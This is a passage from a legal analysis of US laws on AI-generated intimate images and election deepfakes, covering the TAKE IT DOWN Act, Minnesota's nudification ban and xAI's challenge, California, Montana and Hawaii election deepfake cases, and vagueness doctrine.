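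Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object more to the removal duty than to the criminal provisions. A platform that ignores a valid request risks penalties, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from suit, so a cautious platform will remove whatever people complain about. Federal copyright law also has a removal process, but it lets the poster contest a removal and penalizes people who knowingly make false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. Its removal section also lacks the criminal provisions' exception for matters of public concern. A politician photographed half-undressed at a lobbyist's party could therefore demand removal of a picture that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, warned that people could misuse the process. Before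 the bill passed, Trump told Congress that he intended to use it himself.

The best argument for the short deadline is that copies spread quickly and a victim gains little from a correct decision a month later. That justifies fast removal, but it does not explain why the poster has no way to get a lawful image restored afterward.

The Act's constitutionality appears largely untested. An early prosecution in Ohio ended in a guilty plea in 2026, so it produced no ruling on the free-speech objections.

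### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Act punishes people who publish an image and regulates the platforms that host it. It does not punish someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it, or the company whose software made it. Minnesota's HF 1606 does apply to the software company. It passed the state House 132–1 and the state Senate 65–0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

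Under the statute, printed in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, software "nudifies" an image or video if it alters or generates it "to depict an intimate part" that was not in the original picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to that person. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of an intimate part, which is "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast."

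The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising a service that does either. A violator faces a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use." The person shown can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, and for punitive damages. The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill," meaning a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment.

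#### The evidence of harm

Legislators heard from three women whom the same man had targeted. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she did not know who had seen the images. Jessica Guistolise said the man had taken a family photo from her private Facebook page and had made such images of more than 80 women. Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt.

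RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, told legislators that nudification apps had over 24 million users in a single month. The state also cites an estimate that xAI's model Grok produced about three million realistic sexualized images in the eleven days after its image-editing feature launched on X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The testimony is strong evidence that fabricated images cause serious injury. The figures show how common the problem is but are less useful for judging HF 1606, because a "sexualized" image is not necessarily one the law forbids and some of the people shown may have asked for the edit. The law is also easiest to defend when applied to images of recognizable children.

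#### No exception for consent

One of the main objections in xAI's suit is that the law applies even if the person shown agreed to the image. Techdirt quotes Kathryn Tewson, a critic of both Musk and AI tools, who pointed out that Grok would violate the law by changing a picture of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini, even if she asked it to.

The state replies that adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take them with a camera. It relies on a federal appeals ruling that rejected a challenge to the ban on breaking copy protection. The challengers described a hypothetical teacher who wanted to extract a scene from a DVD for her class, and the court answered that she could fast-forward to it on a DVD player instead. But a camera cannot always substitute for an AI model. For example, a woman considering breast reconstruction after cancer may want to see how she would look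 afterward, which a camera cannot show her.

A more practical defense is that a service can't easily verify consent. If the law had an exception for consent, a stalker could tick a box saying his victim had agreed. This is a good reason to require proof of consent, at least for pictures of other people, but a weak reason to forbid consensual images altogether.

#### Body parts that people show in public

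xAI also objects that the definition covers ordinary pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear. "Breast" is not limited to women, and "inner thigh" covers a part of the body that anyone in running shorts may show. The federal Act is much narrower here. Apart from sexual conduct, it mostly covers bare genitals, the anus and the female nipple.

The state replies that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, while a fully clothed man whom software depicts in one has lost control over how he presents his body. This is a plausible account of a dignity interest, but the law sets the same maximum penalty for a picture of a man's thigh as for a picture of his genitals. The state adds that Minnesota's courts could read "intimate part" narrowly, and asks the federal court to put the question to the state's supreme court before ruling against the law. A narrow reading would eliminate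 some of xAI's best examples, though "inner thigh" is hard to read narrowly.

The law also makes no exception for images with political, medical or artistic value. The state says satire doesn't need one because it is not realistic enough to be believed. But a satirical image can show an unbelievable event and still show a believable body. If someone generated a photorealistic picture of a governor wrestling a bear shirtless outside the capitol, nobody would think that the fight took place, but a reasonable viewer might well think that the chest was his. The state also says that satirists can make such pictures by hand in Photoshop, which the law exempts. That limits satire to people with the skill or money to do so, and the exemption also lets skilled abusers use Photoshop.

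#### Liability for general-purpose tools

Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, can restore family photographs or make coloring pages, unlike apps that exist only to undress people in images. xAI says it forbids users to nudify real people and tries to block them from doing so. Minnesota's HF 1606 has no exception for companies that make such efforts, and it applies even if the company doesn't know about the violation. If a filter stopped all but twenty forbidden edits in a year, the company could still face penalties of up to $10 million. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines.

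The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that xAI chose to offer a tool that makes nudification effortless and should bear the consequences. It cites xAI's own 2026 figures of more than 50,000 suspended accounts, over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests. It also notes that xAI can turn off the feature selectively, so the law does not threaten the rest of the product.

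xAI proposes relying on existing laws against sharing, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own deepfake statute. The state responds that the images multiplied while those laws were in force, and that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. It also argues that the harm occurs when the software creates the image, because the user who asked for it sees it immediately. This is the state's strongest case for regulating the tool. A law against sharing can do nothing about a man who makes images of 80 women and shows them to nobody, and a victim may have no practical way to find an anonymous one who does share them. But it doesn't explain the missing elements. Minnesota could have regulated tools while exempting consensual images and giving some protection to companies with effective safeguards.

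#### Which test applies

The state argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It also argues that xAI can't assert its users' speech rights, because the company punishes users for the acts the law forbids. But xAI and its user may well want the same thing in a dispute over the bikini picture.

The state also describes HF 1606 as a rule about conduct, because it regulates a feature of a tool. If a court agreed, only intermediate scrutiny would apply. This argument is hard to reconcile with *Chiles*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado relabel speech as conduct. HF 1606 defines the forbidden feature by what the resulting picture shows, so a court would probably treat the law as content-based unless it decided that generated images are not speech.

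HF 1606 looks vulnerable if strict scrutiny applies. xAI points out that Minnesota defended its earlier law in *Casillas* by relying on many safeguards that HF 1606 lacks. The earlier law's treatment of consent and the sharer's state of mind, along with its exemptions, helped it survive. The state now cites *Casillas* for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images are unprotected speech, but the court in that case applied strict scrutiny, which it would not have needed to do if the images were unprotected.

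An overbreadth challenge by xAI is less certain to succeed. The law has many valid applications, and the state says the company has offered no figures on how often people use Grok to make protected images that the law forbids.

#### The litigation so far

No court has decided these questions. Judge Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on July 31, 2026 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, largely because of the company's delay and without ruling on the First Amendment claim. In between, the state filed a motion to dismiss, which the court put on hold, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed on September 4, and Frank then refused to block the law during the appeal, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reported on September 9.

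The Eighth Circuit, however, granted xAI an injunction pending appeal on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News reports described the law as on hold, although xAI had asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

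Courts normally consider a party's chance of success before granting such an order, so the order is encouraging for xAI. It also suggests that the judges did not think xAI had waited too long, although eight months earlier the same court had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because of a much longer delay. But the judges did not explain the order, so it does not show which of xAI's objections, if any, persuaded them. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

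## Election deepfakes and the demand for narrow tailoring

More than half of the states have passed laws on deepfakes in election communications, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen (The Washington Times, 2026). These laws have fared worse in court than the laws on sexual images. Federal judges have ruled against the state in First Amendment challenges to California's law, Montana's law and Hawaii's Act 191 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). An attack on a candidate shortly before a vote is the kind of speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly, whereas a fake nude of a private person adds nothing to public debate. A state can't remove the protection for such an attack merely by showing that it is false.

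### False statements after *Alvarez*

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the federal Stolen Valor Act. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute 6–3. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, reasoned that laws against fraud and defamation require some "legally cognizable harm" as well as a lie, and that falsity alone is not enough to justify punishment. He added that the government could expose liars by publishing a database of medal winners. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less strict test but agreed with the result because Congress could have written a narrower law.

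Even the dissenters, who would have let Congress punish lies about medals, were wary of policing political claims. Justice Alito wrote that on some subjects it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth." Two federal appeals courts later struck down older state bans on false campaign statements: Minnesota's, which covered ballot questions, in 2014, and Ohio's, which covered candidates, in 2016. Neither case involved synthetic media, so states could still argue that a convincing fake recording is worse than a false statement in a leaflet.

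### California's AB 2839

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," released a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew over 100 million views, and Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal." On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) sets out this history and the main elements of one of the bills, AB 2839:

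- Content: audio or images, digitally made or altered, that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record.
- Harm: the fake showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Similar provisions covered fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result.
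- State of mind: the person distributed the fake knowingly and "with malice."
- Timing: the ban began 120 days before an election. For fakes that did not depict candidates, it continued for 60 days afterward.
- Suits: anyone who received the fake could sue the person who distributed it for damages.
- Label: satire and parody were lawful only with a disclosure. In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text.

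Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, fifteen days after Newsom signed it. California had argued that the law covered only knowing lies that cause tangible harm, which *Alvarez* allows states to punish. Mendez answered that *Alvarez* refers to harms the law already recognizes, such as invasion of privacy or the impersonation of an officer, and that damage to "electoral integrity" isn't one of them. He also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the rule that a state may not punish libel against the government itself. That precedent fits a fake about an elections office better than one about a candidate, because *Sullivan* lets a public official sue over a deliberate defamatory lie.

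California did not appeal the injunction. Two more plaintiffs, the satire site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, joined the case, and Mendez ruled for all three in August 2025.

#### Content, viewpoint and speaker

By the time the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to survive at least strict scrutiny. Judge Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain election topics and only to false depictions, which made it content-based, and it favored some speakers. For example, candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages.

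The most serious defect was viewpoint discrimination. AB 2839 punished fakes that could hurt a candidate and permitted flattering ones. For example, it would have allowed a fake video of a candidate pulling a child from a river but prohibited one of her walking past the child. Defamation law is just as one-sided, since nobody can sue over a flattering lie, but it covers only unprotected speech. AB 2839 also covered protected speech, so California couldn't justify the law's one-sidedness in the same way.

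The finding on viewpoint also led Mendez to reject California's argument that *Moody* required the court to compare the law's valid applications with its invalid ones. He reasoned that a law that discriminates on its face does so every time the state applies it. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court, without making such a comparison, struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. Mendez also extended *Iancu* to distinctions between topics and speakers, which is less secure because the case concerned viewpoint. A ban on both flattering and damaging fakes would still be content-based, but challengers might have to make the comparison that *Moody* requires.

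#### A compelling interest, but a poor fit

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state had pointed to a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote. It also had expert evidence that political deepfakes can change how people vote and whether they trust the result. AB 2839 failed because the state had other ways to pursue that interest, and Mendez named several:

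- punishing only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation,
- covering only checkable facts about the time, date, place or manner of voting,
- letting only candidates who were actually harmed sue,
- relying on fact-checkers and counterspeech, or paying for public education about AI.

The state's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to counteract. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez held that California had the burden of proof and had offered no substantial evidence that such methods would fail.

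Some of these alternatives would do much less than AB 2839. For example, a law limited to candidates' defamation claims would not cover a fake of a candidate announcing that she has quit the race, unless it injured her reputation. California could have argued that a less restrictive method counts as an alternative only if it protects elections about as well. But it needed evidence to compare the methods, and the judge found that California had not even shown that it explored the others before choosing a ban.

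#### The label on parody

California also argued that the ban did not threaten satirists, because parody does not pretend to be authentic and so falls outside it. Yet the state had earlier told the court that a voter who came across the Harris video could have thought it was real. If so, Kohls needed the label, which would have filled the whole frame of his video. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke," and he applied strict scrutiny to the label requirement because it compelled noncommercial speech.

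The state asked Judge Mendez to strike out only the rule on text size. He refused because the remaining law would require labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to be believed. In 2024 he had left one requirement in force, a spoken disclosure in audio recordings at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. In 2025 he struck that down too, because it applied only to candidates' fakes of themselves. He had written in the 2024 order that a narrow enough labeling rule might be constitutional, so a state could try again with a smaller label that applies more evenly.

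The final judgment protects fewer people than the first injunction did. The 2024 order stopped California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the blocked provisions against anyone. The 2025 order stops them from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs only. Anyone else sued under the law can cite Mendez's reasoning, but other judges do not have to follow it.

### The platform law and the appeal

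The second bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to take reports of deceptive election content and remove it. Mendez held that Section 230 overrides the law as applied to X Corp., which runs X, and the video platform Rumble (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). He did not rule on the First Amendment objections. Both companies host what their users post, so the ruling does not protect someone who makes a deepfake.

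California appealed on September 19, 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a public-interest law firm that represents Kohls, says the arguments in the appeal concern AB 2655, which suggests the state has not contested the ruling on AB 2839. The platforms filed their answering brief in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. If the court decides the case on Section 230 alone, it will not address how far a state may restrict the deepfakes themselves.

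### Montana's law and the satirical mailers

Montana passed its own law, Senate Bill 25, in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *13-35-801. Definitions* (2025) defines a deepfake as AI-generated content or synthetic media that depicts a candidate or party with intent "to injure the reputation" of that candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter." The content must also appear to show something that did not happen or give a fundamentally different impression from the original. The code's *13-35-802. Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) bars anyone "working in an official election capacity" from paying for an election ad within 60 days of the start of voting if they knew or should have known that it was a deepfake. The ad is lawful if it carries a disclosure, in the state's words, that it shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic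 or truthful." Unlike California's law, Montana's exempts satire and parody without requiring a label.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent mailers that attacked three candidates' voting records. Two of the mailers showed candidates wearing pronoun pins and holding pride flags. The third showed a candidate at a gas pump that spilled dollar bills, with the price given as an "Arm" and a "Leg." All three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who began investigating.

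Bartel and the committee sued in May 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on their behalf, argued that Montana's law is harsher than the laws California and Hawaii had already lost in court. California's law required knowledge and malice and Hawaii's required recklessness, but carelessness is enough to violate Montana's. A candidate can seek up to $10,000 without proving a loss, and repeated violations can lead to misdemeanor and then felony charges. State senator Janet Ellis, the bill's main sponsor, answered that the law "just requires disclosure," according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. But the required disclosure makes speakers describe their own message as false, and anyone who leaves it out can be prosecuted.

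The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) recounts that Gallus filed a declaration the day before the injunction hearing in August, saying that the mailers "fall squarely" within satire and that he would dismiss the complaints. He reached that view about four months after the first complaint. As written, Montana's satire exemption was better than California's, but it did not prevent an investigation of Bartel during the primary season.

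Judge Susan Watters held that the promised dismissals did not end the case. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she found the earlier complaints and Gallus's response to them gave Bartel and the committee good reason to fear enforcement over their ads for the November election. On September 16 she granted them a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she reasoned that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint and is not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections.

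The court most likely found viewpoint discrimination because the words "injure the reputation" apply to attacks but not to praise. The state had a somewhat better answer than California did, since "otherwise deceive a voter" could also cover a flattering fake. But when there is no intent to deceive, the law still covers an exaggerated image meant to injure a candidate and not one meant to flatter. Removing "injure the reputation" would resolve that objection, though the law would still be content-based.

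Watters limited the order to Bartel and his committee because of *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

### Why Minnesota can still enforce its law

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent, within a set period before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued in September 2024. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2025), which represents them too, says Franson often reshares videos like his. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit let the state keep enforcing the law without deciding whether it is constitutional.

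Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him with a real injury. He labels his videos as parody, and the statute covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. His labels did not prevent him from suing in California, because that state's law required a label of a particular size and the state's lawyers had conceded that the Harris video could fool a voter. Franson lost because she waited sixteen months to go to court. Bartel, by contrast, went to court less than three weeks after the first complaint against him, when the state was already investigating.

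Minnesota's law may be in more danger when a court reaches the First Amendment question. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, struck down the state's ban on false statements about ballot questions, even though the ban required the speaker to know that a statement was false or to act with reckless disregard for the truth. Minnesota would have to persuade the court that realistic audio and video justify a different result. X Corp. filed a separate suit against the deepfake law in April 2025, raising First Amendment and Section 230 claims. That suit appears to be still pending, without a ruling on the law's validity.

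### A fake on the night before the vote

The states' best argument is that deepfakes are more convincing and spread faster than the lies in the older cases. Readers of a leaflet have to trust whoever wrote it, whereas a good fake recording seems to let voters hear the candidate for themselves. Kennedy's remedy in *Alvarez*, a government list of medal winners, also works poorly here because nobody can list everything a candidate has never said.

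The New Hampshire robocall went out two days before the primary, which left little time to correct it. Mendez defended counterspeech in his 2024 order by quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927), but Brandeis made more speech the remedy only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. When there is time, counterspeech can work well. One critic of Bartel's mailers replied that it was hypocritical of him to attack a vote he had also cast, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

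Suppose instead that at nine the night before a mayoral election, someone posts a fake recording of a candidate promising a donor that she will close the town's only hospital. She can deny it within the hour and a local station can report the denial, but many people who heard the recording will still vote before they learn it is fake. Platforms' adoption of tools like Community Notes does not resolve this problem, because it does not show how quickly corrections reach the people who saw a fake. Counterspeech probably fails for some of these voters, which could change the result of a close race.

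AB 2839 would have done little for the candidate either. No court could hear her case before the polls opened, and damages awarded a year later would not change the result. The law could have helped only by deterring the person who made the recording, and only if that person was traceable and afraid of a lawsuit. The law also restricted speech throughout the four months before the election, when candidates usually have time to answer. Kohls released the Harris video 102 days before the election, within AB 2839's 120-day period.

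A state that defends its ban by arguing that there is too little time to correct a fake before the vote should limit the ban to the last few days before an election, and to fakes that the sender intends voters to believe. It would also need evidence that corrections arrive too late. Such a law would have a far better chance of surviving than AB 2839, but a judge might still strike it down. Campaigns faced last-minute smears long before AI, and courts have not treated a political lie as unprotected just because it came late in a campaign.

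### Lies about when and how to vote

States have more power to punish false statements about voting itself. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." Mendez suggested limiting AB 2839 to such statements, citing an article by Volokh that contrasts lies about election procedures with lies about campaigns and officials. The challengers in Montana also accept that the state may enforce its existing ban on voter interference and coercion.

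A state sets the date of an election and the location of the polls, so it can prove that a statement about them is false without judging anyone's politics. The harm is also specific, because someone who believes that voting takes place on Wednesday will miss an election held on Tuesday. A ban on deliberate lies about when or where to vote would apply equally to an AI-generated video of the secretary of state and to a typed text message, and it would rarely affect satire if it required an intent to mislead. AB 2839's provisions on ballots and voting machines went much further. A fake could violate them by undermining confidence in the result, even if it misled no one about how to vote.

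The robocall, California's strongest example, comes close to this narrower category. It imitated Biden and told Democrats to save their votes for November, which falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. It also impersonated a sitting president, and *Alvarez* mentions impersonating an officer among the lies that a state may be able to punish. New Hampshire prosecuted the political consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, under laws on voter suppression and on impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in 2025, but the Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million.

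## Laws too unclear to obey (vagueness)

Hawaii's election deepfake law failed in court for much the same reasons as California's, but also because a federal judge found it unconstitutionally vague. A law is vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its terms are so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they choose. The rule against vague laws comes from the guarantee of due process, which binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth.

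An ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, had both defects. It punished "vagrants," including "rogues and vagabonds," "common night walkers" and "persons who use juggling." The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) because people could not be sure which evening walks were criminal and the police had almost complete freedom to decide.

### How clear a law has to be

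Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. Under *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, a 1982 case about drug paraphernalia, they are stricter with criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights. According to Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, they are more lenient with civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require scienter (a state of mind such as knowledge or intent). A chatbot law can fall into both groups, since it may impose civil fines on a business and also restrict speech.

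Speech gets extra protection from vague laws because people who are unsure what is illegal tend to avoid legal speech too. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that unclear laws lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear laws do. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people demonstrating beside an Illinois high school over Black students' grievances. He was fined $25 under an ordinance against willfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session.

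Marshall called the question close but upheld the ordinance. The words "tends to disturb" might have troubled him on their own. But Illinois's highest court had read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, so he concluded that the court would limit Rockford's ordinance to actual or imminent disruption. The ordinance also measured disruption against a school's normal activity. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" passersby because annoyance is completely subjective.

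The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send or show minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online but defined neither term. In *Reno v. ACLU*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) asked whether a speaker could be confident that posting a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape would be legal. The government argued that "patently offensive" came from the *Miller* obscenity test, which is not vague. The Court answered that a term can be clear as part of a definition but unclear by itself, just as "trunk" is clear in a description of a large gray animal but can otherwise mean luggage or a swimsuit.

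The Court ruled against these provisions under the First Amendment and did not decide whether they also violated due process. Unclear wording can therefore count against a speech law even if no court holds the law void for vagueness.

The federal ban on aiding foreign terrorist groups, which survived strict scrutiny, also survived a vagueness claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the challengers wanted to teach a Kurdish group, the PKK, to use international law and petition the United Nations. They argued that "training" and "expert advice or assistance" were too vague. But Congress had defined both terms. "Training" means teaching a "specific skill" rather than "general knowledge." The law also applied only to people who knew of the group's connection to terrorism. The challengers asked whether a geography course would count, but they did not plan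 to teach one. The law clearly covered what they did plan to teach. Like the employees in *Broadrick*, they could not rely on doubts about whether it covered other conduct.

### Hard to apply, or no standard at all

In *Williams*, the case on offers of child sexual abuse material, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. Suppose a state bans certain AI images of real people under 18. A developer may struggle to tell whether a face belongs to a 17-year-old or a 19-year-old, but the person's age is still a definite fact. If the state instead bans "unsettling" images, no investigation could settle whether a picture qualifies.

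A law that refers to risk may or may not be too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, even though some crimes clearly pose such a risk. *Crimmigration and Vagueness* (Koh, 2019) explains that the clause was too vague because of its wording together with the method courts used to apply it. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime instead of examining what the defendant had done. The decision therefore does not make every law that mentions risk unconstitutional.

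Vagueness rulings are hard to predict. The legal scholar Johnson (2023) argues that the usual two-part test hardly explains the outcomes of the Supreme Court's vagueness cases.

### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii passed Act 191 in 2024. Its ban, in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Distribution of materially deceptive media; prohibited; penalties*, runs from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year until the general election. During that time, nobody may recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of either "the risk of harming the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate" or the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters." The Act defines such media by four conditions:

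- It is an "advertisement," which means almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side.
- It shows someone saying or doing something they did not say or do.
- A reasonable viewer or listener would believe it.
- Someone made it with AI, certain machine-learning techniques or "digital technology."

Broadcasters and cable and satellite companies are exempt unless they helped create the fake. Online platforms, cloud providers and streaming services are exempt for other people's content unless they know it is deceptive and intend to deceive a Hawaii resident. The sentence in the Act that exempts them also mentions "a developer or provider of any technology used" to make a fake, but its grammar makes it unclear whether the exemption covers the developer or only a platform that carries the developer's content. A fake with a prescribed disclaimer is also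 lawful. The Act has no exemption for satire.

A first offense is a petty misdemeanor, a second within five years is a misdemeanor, and a violation intended to cause violence is a felony. The person depicted and groups representing voters likely to be deceived can sue for damages.

The Babylon Bee, the satire site that also challenged California's law, sued over Hawaii's ban in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels." Hawaii argued that no reasonable viewer believes satire. Judge Shanlyn Park noted that readers had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, and ruled for the challengers on January 30, 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume.

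#### The ruling on speech

Most of the opinion in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in 2026, concerns the First Amendment. Judge Park applied strict scrutiny because the Act singled out election content and treated some speakers better than others. Unlike the judge in California, she did not find viewpoint discrimination on the law's face, since a flattering fake can also change votes. But she thought enforcement would probably be one-sided, because candidates don't sue over fakes that help them.

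The judge accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in election integrity, but held that the Act was not narrowly tailored. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected only that teaching media literacy would take more resources than a ban. Hawaii already had a law against knowingly publishing false information about when and where to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state offered no evidence that its existing laws were insufficient.

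Park also found the Act substantially overbroad. The Act did not define "digital technology," and the term could include any edit to an image, however minor. The state conceded that the Act covered a direct message that only one person saw. For the same reasons, she held the Act invalid as applied to the two challengers.

#### The ruling on vagueness

Park's vagueness ruling takes up about three of the opinion's 38 pages and mainly concerns the words about risk. She held that these words made speakers rely on their own assessment of a risk instead of a clear, objective standard. She also held that they let officials judge the risk by their own values and biases, which could lead to enforcement against disfavored views. She said the undefined terms she had discussed under overbreadth added to the vagueness.

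The judge did not hold that "artificial intelligence" or "materially deceptive media" was vague in itself, and the Act defines both terms. She also followed a 2015 appeals court ruling that Hawaii's definition of "advertisement" was precise enough.

The vagueness ruling is easier to criticize than the one on speech. O'Brien said that she intended to persuade people not to vote for Green, or would recklessly disregard the risk of doing so, and Park found that O'Brien's lifelike images would easily meet the believability test. The state could therefore argue that the Act clearly covered O'Brien. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, a person whose speech a law clearly covers cannot claim that she lacked fair notice, but Park did not discuss that rule. Park's point that the Act gave officials too much discretion in enforcing it is harder to criticize, because the challengers in *Humanitarian Law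 Project* had not made that argument.

The words about risk are a problem, though, because almost any political message carries some risk of changing a vote. If every such risk counts, the clause is clear but excludes almost nothing, which is an overbreadth problem. If only a serious risk counts, the Act does not say how serious. Disruption under Rockford's ordinance could be measured against a normal school day, but an election has no comparable baseline.

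Hawaii chose not to appeal, according to a press release from the challengers' lawyers (Hawai'i Free Press' *Case closed* (2026)), so no higher court has reviewed Park's reasoning. Her order permanently bars the officials named in the suit from enforcing the Act, but it does not bind candidates who sue privately. State officials agreed to pay $118,237.47 in fees and costs if the legislature appropriates the money in 2027 (Alliance Defending Freedom's *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs* (2026)).

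### Five terms that recur in AI bills

Each term in the table could appear in a bill without a definition. The suggested wordings are examples, and they address clarity rather than overbreadth.

| Term | Borderline output | What the developer cannot know in advance | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | A phone merges several shots of a family so that everyone's eyes are open | Whether ordinary camera software counts | "Software that generates a person, object or spoken words that were not in the original recording" |
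| "Materially deceptive" | A mayor gives a real speech, but the crowd is twice its actual size | Whether the size of the crowd is important enough | "Shows a person saying words they did not say, or attending an event they did not attend" |
| "Realistic" | A painted portrait of a senator looks like a photograph on a small screen | How closely the viewer will look | "A reasonable adult viewing the image at full size would take it for an unedited photograph" |
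| "Harm" | A chatbot correctly reports that a restaurant failed an inspection, and customers stay away | Whether lost business counts, and whether a true statement can be harmful | "Physical injury, or financial loss caused by a false statement of fact" |
| "Reasonable care" | A chatbot gives an accurate drug dose to a user who falsely claims to be a nurse | How much testing and filtering is enough | "Tests the model against the listed risks before release and fixes reported failures within 30 days" |

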